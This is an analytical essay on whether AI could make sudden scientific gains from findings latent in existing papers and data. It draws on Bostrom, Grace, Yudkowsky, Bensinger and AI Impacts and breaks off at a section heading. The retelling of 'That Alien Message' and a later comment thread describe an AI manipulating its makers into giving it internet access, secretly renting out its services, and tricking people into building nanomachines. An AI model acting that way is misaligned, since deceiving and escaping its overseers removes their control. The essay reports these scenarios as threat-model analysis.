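# Data overhang: could AI make sudden advances from data that already exist?

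## What a data overhang is, and what would count as a jump

In the 1980s Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers that nobody had linked before and inferred, from published facts alone, that magnesium might relieve migraine. Clinical trials later supported the idea. Scientists have published far more than anyone can read and stored more measurements than anyone has fully analysed, so there may be many other discoveries like this to make. Some people expect a sufficiently capable AI system to make them very quickly. A *data overhang* is the gap between what people could learn from this material and what they have learned so far.

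The *existing record* consists of published papers and stored experimental and observational data, public or private. A *latent finding* is a true and useful result that the existing record supports but nobody has yet drawn from it.

Findings can stay latent for ordinary reasons. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay from a company that sells literature tools, retells the magnesium case and describes several of them. A paper may be in a badly indexed journal or in a language few specialists read. It may have come out too early for anyone to see its importance. Or, as with migraine, two widely read papers may together imply a finding but have different readers. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". Datasets can also go unnoticed. The University of Utah's *Leveraging AI to Illuminate Scientific "Dark Data"* describes work by the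 computer scientist Manish Parashar and collaborators to help researchers find existing scientific datasets. Some knowledge is never written down, such as laboratory skills that people pass on in person.

The definition is ambiguous about what it means for the existing record to "support" a result. In the magnesium case, Swanson got a good hypothesis from the papers, but only the trials, which were new observations, could establish that magnesium helps patients. The record can therefore support a result weakly, by making it a good bet, or strongly, by establishing it. Estimates of how many latent findings exist will differ greatly depending on which sense the estimator uses.

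### How large the record is

Elicit estimates that on the order of 100 million papers have been published to date. At ten minutes a paper and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need more than 8,000 years to skim them. Finding connections between them is a bigger job than reading them. Swanson made his discovery by comparing two bodies of work, and 100 million papers make about five quadrillion possible pairs. Nearly all of those pairs are worthless, and nobody knows in advance which ones are useful.

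Papers also contain only part of the existing data. The rest includes archives of DNA sequences, protein structures, particle collisions and telescope images, plus whatever companies and hospitals keep private. Elicit mentions the argument that language is "a lossy abstraction over reality" compared with raw data. If so, a system limited to papers would miss things that a system with the measurements could detect.

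The size of the overhang depends on how many latent findings there are and how much they are worth, neither of which can be measured by counting files or terabytes. A sky survey can fill many disks with near-identical images of empty space, while a short table from an old drug trial can hold an important result.

### Bostrom's "content" argument

The idea has an older relative in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One of its chapters asks how long a machine would take to get from human-level intelligence to something radically beyond it. Bostrom models the speed with a single equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives as follows:

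$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether from human engineers or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If effort stays constant and recalcitrance halves, intelligence grows twice as fast.

Bostrom then considers how recalcitrant each possible source of improvement is. Better diet and public health, for instance, have steeply diminishing returns. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance might be very low for "content", meaning what an AI system knows, because human civilization has already produced the material. A smart machine might quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. Effort would probably rise at the same time, since a human-level machine would attract money and attention and could eventually work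 on itself. Bostrom concludes that the transition to superintelligence will likely take between minutes and years, but doesn't rule out decades.

A commenter on the summary calls this source of growth a *content overhang* and points out that the easy gain comes only once, when a system first reads the internet. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, doubted that this gain would still be available when a machine reached human level, since it would surely have read most of the internet by then. Developments so far support her view. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI might develop past human level, notes that today's systems can already memorize large parts of the internet, but does not count them as human-level in general.

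But using up a content overhang does not use up a data overhang. Content is what people already know, so a machine that has absorbed every textbook has matched human knowledge without adding to it. A data overhang consists of results that no person knows. For example, a system could have read both the migraine papers and the magnesium papers without anyone having drawn the conclusion that connects them.

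### Spare chips, unused abilities and the shortage of text

Three other ideas get mixed up with data overhang, partly because two of them share the word.

A *hardware overhang* is spare computing power that a new AI system could take over at short notice. Bostrom discusses it alongside content, noting that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Extra computing power bears on data overhang because it lets analysts get through existing data faster, though it adds nothing to what the data contain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They compare this with an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many human researchers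 as in the 1970s, and human researchers take years to train.

A *capability overhang* is the gap between what a model can do and what its users get it to do. Suppose a model now on sale could spot another link like the one between magnesium and migraine, but nobody has asked it to look. The unused ability is a capability overhang, and the link is part of the data overhang. If no current model could spot the link, there is only a data overhang.

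The shortage of training text seems like the opposite of an overhang. Developers build language models by training them to predict enormous amounts of text, and the models are growing faster than the supply of new text. Genewein and colleagues call this the data wall and cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* says that developers now improve the quality of their data by drawing on what human experts can do, but that this "reservoir" is empty above human level.

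There can be too little data and too much unexploited data at once, because the two claims concern different uses of the same pages. The data wall means that developers have already trained on most of the good text, so another pass teaches the model little about predicting text. That does not show whether anyone has worked out everything that follows from those pages. Much of the existing record is also not prose.

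### What *From AGI to ASI* says about existing data

Genewein and colleagues define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every field. They discuss four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and AI systems that speed up AI research. They do not list mining stored results for new findings as a route, and they discuss existing data mainly as training material. Their closest idea to a data overhang is that papers, proofs and software save effort for later users, so each generation of AI systems can build on the previous generation's work.

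They are cautious about whether more thinking can replace more observation. They write that adding artificial researchers speeds up only the cognitive part of research. Somebody still has to run experiments and collect data, and how much computing power helps with that depends on the field. They also describe an "embodied bottleneck": an AI system might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical or biological processes involved.

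They add a more speculative obstacle, the "abstraction barrier", which they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. On this hypothesis, systems that learn from human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the scientific content limited to what people knew before Newton. It seems highly improbable to them that such a model would reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

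That is probably right, but the example combines two shortages. A pre-Newtonian library lacks calculus and the concept of universal gravitation, and it also lacks nearly all the measurements of electricity, light and atoms on which the later theories rest. If the model failed, either shortage could be the cause, and the difference matters a lot for data overhang. Genewein and colleagues quote a cleaner test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is to give an AI system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Einstein reached the theory from roughly that record, so the record was evidently sufficient for a good enough analyst, and the test varies only the analyst. In 2025 Hassabis thought the answer was clearly no. A system that passed would have extracted a latent finding of the highest importance.

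### Jumps in AI and jumps in technology

A *capability jump* is an advance well above the earlier trend. The jump may be in AI itself, with systems suddenly able to do more, which is what Bostrom's equation is about. Or it may be in the technology that AI makes possible, such as medicines, materials and machines. Genewein and colleagues make much the same distinction between progress in AI and progress in research and technology, and they include making breakthroughs widely available in the second.

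A jump in a field such as materials science or medicine can happen without a jump in AI capability, and vice versa. An ordinary AI system might find an excellent battery material in thirty-year-old measurements without AI becoming any more capable. A far more capable system might arrive without changing the course of medicine for years, while clinical trials run. The exception is a latent finding about AI research itself, which would improve the systems that search the data.

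People also run "fast" together with "sudden". The research group AI Impacts offers a way to keep them apart. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For a measure that has been rising in a straight line, that comes to

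$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{improvement from the advance}}{\text{past improvement per year}}$$

Computer chess had a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified around five when it wrote its page on them, and knew of several other likely cases. The count leaves out measures that go from zero to something, such as the number of scooters made by a new brand, because the first one counts as infinitely many years of progress but doesn't matter. The count also depends on judgment about how to extend the old trend. The page dates from when the game-playing program AlphaZero was the recent surprise in AI, so the low base rate describes technology in general and isn't based on current systems.

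Growth can be very fast without any discontinuity. If a field's yearly gain rises by 30% every year, it will be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade, even though each year's gain is only 30% larger than the one before. AI Impacts argues that when AI systems improve AI, each step would similarly be only a little quicker than the last, though the result might look much like a jump from outside.

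The choice of measure matters just as much, so anyone who predicts a jump from stored data should say which measure they expect to jump. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could push the number of known or predicted shapes far above trend while the number of approved drugs stayed on trend.

### Three views

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a field normally makes 100 useful findings a year, and the existing record holds another 2,000 that nobody has yet extracted. If a single new AI system can reach all of them and finish the analysis in a few months, the field gains twenty years of progress at once, which would be among the larger discontinuities on record. If instead ten successive systems, one a year, can each reach 200 more, the field runs at three times its old speed for a decade, but each new system brings only two years' worth of extra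 progress. In the first case, the findings are all just beyond the ability of present systems, while in the second they are spread across a range of higher ability levels. A third possibility is that the figure of 2,000 is wrong, because the findings people most want were never in the record.

The *sudden-release view* is that AI will extract many latent findings in a short burst once it is capable enough. It might do this, as a commenter on the essay *The great data integration schlep* imagines, by learning from open papers and building its own specialised prediction tools from public datasets. The *gradual-use view* extends Grace's doubt from the internet to the whole record. On this view, successive AI systems extract latent findings as they become able to, leaving too few for a large burst later. The *new-observations view* is that no analyst, however clever, can answer the important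 open questions from the existing record. Tom Reed comes close to this view when he doubts that a "data centre of geniuses" with little contact with the wider economy could find a cure for Alzheimer's.

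## The case that a superintelligence would get a sudden gain from existing data

The sudden-release view needs five things to be true:

1. The existing record holds many latent findings.
2. People have missed them because people can only read, remember and infer so much. The evidence itself is good enough.
3. A superintelligence would not have those limits, and it could run as many copies at high speed.
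4. Most of the findings will still be latent when it arrives.
5. People or machines could put enough of them to use quickly.

If existing data contain undiscovered findings, and all that was missing was a good enough analyst, such an analyst will gain a lot from the data. The gain will be sudden only if weaker systems haven't already made most of those discoveries, and it will change technology suddenly only if people can use the findings without years of trials or construction. People who hold something like this view tend to argue for one or two of these premises at a time, usually as part of a broader case that advanced AI is dangerous.

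### A message from the stars

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. His *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about people who have very little data and a lot of time to think about it.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by present standards and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, the stars begin to change. Once a second, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the changes are evenly timed only as seen from Earth. People read the sequence of brighter and dimmer stars as a string of bits.

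Analysts soon find that the bits fall into groups of 32, each with four 8-bit parts, and that neighbouring groups differ in only a few bits. After 16,384 bits the sequence starts to approximately repeat, much as one row of a picture resembles the next. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, people have a grid of 512 by 256 groups, or 4,194,304 bits. That is about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo.

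After years of work on this grid, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to simple rules. To catch theories that fit the data only in hindsight, researchers sometimes show new students the first 32 rows and have them predict the other 224.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. The grids turn out to be frames of a film. The third frame shows how the objects' motion changes, and physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth frame adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

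Eventually the humans conclude that their universe is a simulation on a computer belonging to the senders, aliens who are not very bright. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, then read a few alien physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had". They solve the alien counterpart of protein folding, send instructions to alien laboratories, and trick someone into mixing the vials that arrive in the mail, which produces self-assembling nanomachines. This takes three days in the aliens' time, which is half a billion years for the humans.

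The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its makers. The physics papers are a small example of a data overhang, because the aliens had already run the experiments and published the results, and the humans, who were better analysts, then learned more from them.

The story mainly illustrates how far a civilisation of good scientists could get with an enormous amount of thinking time per observation. The humans are clever but still human, so superior reasoning explains less of their success than one might expect. Half a billion years pass for them in three days of the aliens' time, a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one. At that ratio, the ten years between frames last about five milliseconds for the aliens.

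Part of the story counts against the sudden-release view, because a planet full of Einsteins worked on the first grid for years and could not settle which of two theories was right until they received two minutes of new data. The third grid then forced a major revision. Analysts with only the first grid would still have been unable to choose between the theories, though Yudkowsky can fairly reply that they needed very little new data. He also chose how much information the message contained, so we can't infer from the story how much real datasets contain.

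### The falling apple

The moral of Yudkowsky's essay is that "even Einstein did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Such a superintelligence would correctly revise the probability of every hypothesis as evidence came in.

The number three probably comes from acceleration. If an apple is at heights $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in three frames separated by a time $\Delta t$, its acceleration is roughly

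$$a \approx \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{\Delta t^2}$$

Two frames give only a speed. Yudkowsky adds that the machine might guess the theory from one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass, presumably because the bend is evidence of a force.

It is easy to remember this claim as stronger than it is. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. That is support in the weak sense, as with magnesium and migraine, and the machine would still need other evidence to establish the theory. (The blogger titotal published a critical investigation of the claim in 2023.)

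Yudkowsky argues that the machine would think of general relativity because the physics of our universe is not very complicated in absolute terms, and because mathematicians often explore simple structures before anyone needs them. For example, Bernhard Riemann worked out the curved geometries of general relativity long before Einstein used them. A strong enough reasoner would already have many such ideas.

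### How many observations an answer takes

The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely hypotheses and exactly one is true. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so $k$ bits leave about $N/2^k$ of them. Getting down to one therefore takes

$$k = \log_2 N$$

bits. For a billion hypotheses, that is about 30. If an analyst gets $b$ bits from each observation, the number of observations needed is

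$$n = \frac{\log_2 N}{b}$$

An analyst who gets one bit from each observation needs about 30 observations. At 0.1 bits, which means ruling out about 7% of the remaining candidates each time, the analyst needs about 300.

When the data are fixed, the difference looks much bigger than ten to one. Suppose both analysts have the same 30 observations and can't get more. The efficient one has the answer, while the other has gained only 3 bits and still has 125 million candidates left. An analyst who gets 0.5 bits per observation does far better, narrowing the field to about 30,000, but still doesn't have the answer.

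This may be the best argument for suddenness. As analysts get better, a question can look hopeless until shortly before somebody solves it. But each question has its own threshold, which depends on the number of hypotheses and the amount of relevant data. A burst across all of science would require a great many questions to have thresholds close together, just beyond the reach of earlier systems, and nothing in the arithmetic makes that likely.

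Some hypotheses can start out more likely than others. One with a prior probability of $p$ needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of evidence to become a serious contender, so a theory that starts at one in a thousand needs about 10 bits instead of 30. An analyst who favours simple theories therefore needs less evidence if the truth is simple. A simple truth is more plausible for the laws of motion than for the causes of a disease such as Alzheimer's.

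Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits on what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Repeated data add no information, and data uncorrelated with a quantity don't help to infer it. But Yudkowsky objects to the assumption that because a limit exists, it must be close to human performance. A supernova's power, for example, is limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to withstand.

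Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates those weights on the evidence. Doing this exactly would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data efficiently.

The limit is therefore far above Einstein, but how close a real machine could get to it is a separate question. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, an essay on how an AI that does science would have to reason, points out that a real system can't consider everything and must start from fallible guesses about which hypotheses are likely. These guesses matter less after a few good updates. But according to the essay, even a very good reasoner must also be creative enough to think of the right hypothesis, and must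 still find cheap, low-risk experiments that can distinguish between the candidates.

### Why people would have missed so much

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, gives more concrete reasons to think that human analysts miss much of what their data could show. He points out that people can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory at once. Some discoveries might only occur to a reasoner who can directly see the connections between hundreds of these structures. Human brains also evolved without any selection for science, whereas engineers can design an AI system for it.

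Bensinger adds that scientists and mathematicians have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. Another of Swanson's discoveries is an example. According to *Automated discovery* (2019), some researchers in the 1980s knew that fish oil was good for the blood vessels, and others knew that better circulation helped patients with Raynaud's disease. Swanson put the two facts together, and a trial in 1993 confirmed that fish oil helps such patients.

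That inference takes one step, and any patient reader of both literatures could have made it without a larger working memory. Cases like this are good evidence that people miss things because they haven't read enough, but much weaker evidence that they miss things because they aren't intelligent enough. If most latent findings are of this kind, extracting them takes persistence more than exceptional intelligence, and AI systems well short of superintelligence could do it. The sudden-release view requires a large stock of findings that such systems couldn't extract, and Swanson's discoveries don't show that one exists.

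Speed and numbers could also help. Bensinger notes that developers currently use far more computing power to find a capable model than to run it. A company that had just trained an artificial scientist could therefore run many copies on the same computers. Bensinger also expects knowing all the sciences at once to be worth more than knowing each separately, because findings in one can help with another and one new insight can lead to dozens more. Such broad knowledge would help with cases like Swanson's, where the relevant papers had different readers.

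### What an AI could learn from the internet

In an exchange about existing data in the comments under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a reader asked whether the need for experiments would slow down an AI scientist and give people more time to make AI safe. The reader's example was a system that might propose thousands of possible high-temperature superconductors, which somebody would then have to make and test.

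The respondent replied that the AI could also read scientific papers and draw inferences that humans had failed to draw. They expected that an AI could use data already on the internet to learn "a ton of useful stuff" that humanity doesn't know.

But the respondent also conceded that waiting for experiments might delay a catastrophe by "some number of months", and that the most promising ways to use AI to save the world would involve large numbers of physical experiments. Someone who thinks this way believes in a data overhang but doesn't rely on it much, because if existing data turned out to hold little, the danger would still come, only somewhat later.

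The reader who had asked the question found the reply persuasive and gave protein folding as an example, because the data existed before AlphaFold but nobody could predict structures from sequences with high accuracy. The reader then asked how much more an AI could get from data that nobody had collected to test its new hypotheses. That is a better question than whether existing data are useful at all, but nobody in the thread estimated how much more an AI could get.

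Other commenters debated whether an AI can learn anything new without testing it. One objected that each theory has its own standard for what would count as evidence against it, so old data often can't test a new idea, and gave dark matter as an example. Another answered that a sufficiently intelligent system could form accurate beliefs from any kind of evidence, including experiments that others had run. Both can be right, because an old experiment can test a new theory if it happened to measure the right thing, and how often that happens varies by field.

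AlphaFold is mixed evidence for the sudden-release view. It shows that better analysis can get important results out of stored data, but it was a specialised program, nowhere near a superintelligence. Each success of this kind makes it more plausible that existing data contain undiscovered findings, but also that some of them will be found before a superintelligence exists.

### Whether the findings would still be there

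Anyone who expects a burst must therefore believe that weaker systems won't have enough time or ability to use up the findings first. Bensinger thinks there will be very little time. The post predicts that AI able to match human scientists in the hard sciences will far surpass them immediately or very soon afterwards. It compares this to the board game Go, in which AI went in about a year from being too weak to win a single match against the worst professionals to being unbeatable by the best.

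Bensinger also argues more generally that an AI could surpass human scientists through speed, mathematical ability, more hardware or several other advantages, any one of which might be enough. AI would stay at roughly the human level for long only if none of these advantages took it further. Bensinger adds that even Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for expecting a more gradual transition, does not seem to expect much time between human-level scientific ability and superintelligence. On Bensinger's reading, Christiano expects the long wait to come before AI reaches the human level.

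That last remark points to a gap in the argument. The period that matters for a data overhang begins when AI systems can first extract latent findings in quantity, which may be well before they match human scientists across a whole field. AlphaFold, for example, could not have run a laboratory or written a grant proposal. So even if superintelligence came soon after human-level AI, narrower or weaker systems could already have spent a long time working through the scientific record.

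In the invented field with 2,000 latent findings, the size of the sudden gain depends on when the superintelligence arrives. If weaker systems extract 200 findings a year, 1,800 are left after one year, but only 200 are left after nine, which is two years of the field's ordinary output. The comparison with Go doesn't show which case is more realistic, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, whereas a system that proposes a new migraine treatment has to wait for somebody to test it.

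### From findings to technology

Some people who expect a sudden gain also expect the step from knowledge to technology to be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, argues that a superintelligence could create its own highly productive economy from scratch, whatever the human economy was like at the time. One commenter on the piece goes further, claiming that for a sufficiently good reasoner, knowing how to build almost anything out of atoms "just clicks from a tiny amount of observational data."

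If that were true, the size of the existing record would hardly matter. A few textbooks and a webcam might be enough, and the archives of papers and measurements would be helpful but not necessary. The comment gives no example of engineering knowledge acquired this way, so it is best read as showing how far some people take the argument about efficient inference.

Another reader objected that knowledge isn't enough, because the AI would still need resources, equipment and people to build its factories. The answers were that it could earn money by secretly renting out its services, or could manipulate its owners into giving it what it needed. The humans in Yudkowsky's story do something similar when they send their designs to alien laboratories and find someone to mix the vials.

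These answers address whether an AI could get access to equipment, but not how long the equipment would take to do its work. In *That Alien Message*, the first nanomachines work as designed, with no failed prototypes, after about a century of work on protein folding and some simulated engineering. Real projects that begin with a finding from old data might go through many rounds of failed prototypes.

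### Which premises evidence can test

All five premises are empirical. Mathematics limits what anyone could learn from a given dataset, but it doesn't determine how many useful results existing data support or how close a real machine could get to that limit.

Past discoveries from old papers and stored measurements are evidence about how many latent findings exist and why people overlooked them. Researchers can also measure how well AI systems draw inferences. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for superintelligence based on how well a system can compress data into a model and use it to make predictions. This test has the advantage of not relying on questions with expected human answers. Hassabis's test, which gives a system the information Einstein had, would be closer to real science, though it covers only one discovery.

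Researchers can also measure, field by field, the delay between a finding and its use. The premise that most findings will still be latent when a superintelligence arrives is the hardest to check in advance, because it depends on what AI systems do before then.

The view depends on all five premises, so it is more fragile than Bensinger's argument that any one of several advantages would be enough for AI to surpass human scientists. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole view about a 33% chance.

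## The case that the gain comes early and gradually

People who hold the gradual-use view doubt that most findings latent in existing data will still be undiscovered when a superintelligence arrives. The original argument for this view was about reading, which turned out to be easier than the rest of the work.

### Grace's objection

Bostrom argued that a human-level machine could learn a great deal from the internet. Katja Grace didn't dispute this, but in a 2014 comment under *Superintelligence 6* she asked why such a machine wouldn't have read it already. A machine that reads fast and understands at a human level would have had predecessors that understood a bit less and improved by reading. She made the same argument about hardware. If extra computers are cheap and helpful, a project is probably already running on a lot of them. Data and hardware would be enormous sources of growth for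 an AI "appearing fully formed at human-level", but Grace expected developers to use them up on the way to that level.

To get around this, another member of the reading group suggested that machines below human level might not be able to read at all, so the whole internet would become useful at once. But the same commenter saw that this would still leave unexplained why the ability to read would arrive so abruptly.

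AI Impacts makes the argument more generally, in a list Grace started of possible reasons for sudden progress. If a way of improving AI is cheap, it would be surprising if developers left it unused until the end, so a sudden gain would require the opportunity itself to appear suddenly. AI Impacts was discussing computing power, but the reasoning applies equally to unread papers.

It also weakens the point that a company could run huge numbers of copies of a new artificial scientist. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player, which can spread to millions of machines but replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can enlarge a jump that happens for some other reason, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. A million copies of a new system searching the literature would bring a sudden gain only if the previous system was much worse or wasn't already doing the same job.

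Grace (2018) writes in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that none of the arguments for a jump seemed compelling, but that many people who had thought about the question gave substantial probability to a sudden advance by one group, "so I am probably missing things".

### From reading to inferring

Grace was right about reading, since language models had taken in most of the public text while they were still far below human level at many tasks. But her objection covered only sources of improvement that don't seem to need human-level intelligence to exploit, and drawing new conclusions from what one has read may need it.

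The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist early on why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would surely notice when two facts about symptoms together pointed to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reprints the question. The post's author had joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but was less sure by 2025.

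*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay on what language models lack, offers an explanation. Developers normally freeze a model after training, so it can't learn from its own reasoning. A model also works only when given a task, whereas people keep combining ideas in the background, even when asleep. As a remedy, the essay suggests a program that would pick two stored facts at random and have one model look for a non-obvious connection between them. Another model would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results would go back into the store, where later rounds could combine them with other facts.

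This would be expensive because almost all pairs of facts are useless. The essay uses the human brain to estimate that it would cost at most roughly 20 times as much as ordinary use, and predicts that few ordinary users would pay that for an occasional insight.

The argument about cheap gains doesn't apply directly here, because searching the whole literature for new inferences isn't cheap. But a weaker version does apply. As searching gets cheaper and models get better at it, people will look first where a discovery would be worth most, then move on to less promising places, which would still spread the findings over many years.

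Patel's question now has a partial answer. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI does make such connections in mathematics, where it went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in three years. Progress elsewhere is harder to judge. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions. That is useful, but those conclusions are already in the literature, so they are not latent findings.

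The delay between reading papers and drawing inferences from them gives the sudden-release view some support. From 2023 to 2025, at least, models had read a vast number of papers and Patel was still getting no good answers. Findings can evidently remain unmade for a while after a system has read what it needs to make them. But a large late burst would require them to remain unmade until superintelligence.

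### Earlier acceleration, smaller burst

If weaker systems make many of the discoveries in existing data, science should speed up well before superintelligence, and there should be less left for superintelligence to find. Paul Christiano makes a similar point about AI in general, arguing that people mainly disagree about what will happen before superintelligence, and that a slow transition means AI has a larger impact sooner.

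In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. The impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow transition usually also expect superintelligence later, so the impact may come at a later date too. This correction is fair, and it applies to stored data because the gradual-use view is about which systems will make the discoveries and doesn't by itself give a date for any of them.

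Gradual progress can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which the last stages go by very quickly because AI systems are by then doing the vast majority of AI research.

Christiano also proposes a test. If the transition is slow, world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. One could apply the same test to the yearly number of findings from existing data. Counting findings would be better than measuring output, because a finding can go unused for a long time. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that even AlphaFold 2, the much-improved second version of the protein program, had barely affected the real world. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic.

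### A model of the release

A simple model shows what a burst would require. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose that each latent finding needs some minimum level of AI capability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that AI extracts the finding as soon as it reaches that level. Let $c$ be the current level and $\rho(c)$ the density of findings there, meaning the number per level. Then

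$$\text{findings per year} = \rho(c) \times \frac{dc}{dt}$$

where $dc/dt$ is the number of levels that AI gains in a year.

If 10,000 findings are spread evenly over the scale, with 100 at each level, and capability rises by ten levels a year, AI extracts 1,000 findings a year for ten years. The rate doesn't jump at any point, even when AI becomes superintelligent. With 100,000 findings, AI would extract 10,000 a year, which would be far better for science, but the rate would still be the same every year.

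Now put half of the original 10,000 findings between levels 60 and 62, and spread the other half evenly over the whole scale. For six years, AI extracts 500 findings a year. Then it crosses the crowded stretch in a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks, and extracts

$$5{,}000 + 2 \times 50 = 5{,}100$$

findings. At the earlier rate this would have taken just over ten years, so it would count as a rare and large discontinuity.

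A jump in capability can also produce a burst of findings, even if they are evenly spread across the store. If AI goes from level 60 to level 90 in a few weeks, it releases 3,000 findings, or three years' worth.

Capability could also accelerate without jumping. If AI gains 10 levels in the first year, 20 in the second, 40 in the third, and 80 a year after that, it might extract 1,000 findings in the first year, 2,000 in the second, 4,000 in the third, and the last 3,000 in the next four and a half months. The rate only doubles from one year to the next, but people living through it might well call it sudden.

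The size of the store therefore determines the total possible gain, but the timing depends on how bunched the findings are and how fast capability rises. So the existence of 100 million papers is not, by itself, evidence for a burst.

The model also leaves out the work of searching and checking, which would tend to spread a burst over a longer period. The mathematician Terence Tao says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Terence Tao* that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck is now verifying them. Scientists can settle the merits of one new paper in a few years of debate, but they can't do that for a thousand papers a day. If reviewers could check only 1,000 findings a year, they would need about five years to check the 5,100.

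### Whether ability crosses a threshold

Yudkowsky thinks smooth technical progress often has abrupt results. Only an hour before physicists had a nuclear pile that could sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these weren't slightly slower aeroplanes. Similarly, the first AlphaFold was a sign of what was coming, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein shapes.

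AlphaFold 2 is the most relevant of these, and it shows that a single field can have a threshold. But suppose the model has fifty fields, each with 200 findings that all become reachable at the same level, and that these levels are spread evenly over the scale. The findings in about five fields would then become reachable each year, which again makes 1,000 findings a year. The total across science would grow steadily, even though researchers in any one field would see a burst.

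A burst across science would need a more general threshold, and Yudkowsky gives the human brain as an example. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make useful animals, whereas developers are trying to make useful AI, and people usually make gradual progress on what they are aiming for. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain opened up a huge number of subjects at once, so changes of that kind are possible.

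Sudden advances are possible, but recent AI progress hasn't looked very sudden. Patel notes that even within mathematics, AI has advanced mostly in the parts where answers are easy to verify. If AI keeps improving this unevenly, it will become able to make different kinds of findings from existing data at different times.

AI Impacts argues on economic grounds that a threshold need not cause a sudden jump in value for money. If guns were a hundred times more useful when their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second than at just under, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better guns would cost so much more. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

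This argument seems weak for latent findings in particular. A gun maker would know what the faster bullet was worth, but nobody knows what level of AI would reveal a treatment hidden in old trial data, so nobody can work out how much to spend on reaching that level early. A cluster of valuable findings could therefore come as a surprise.

Researchers disagree about how likely a very fast rise in capability is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Either estimate leaves a real possibility that AI capability would rise through much of the remaining range in a short time. The findings still left would then come close together, even if their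 difficulty was evenly spread.

### Whether many findings become reachable together

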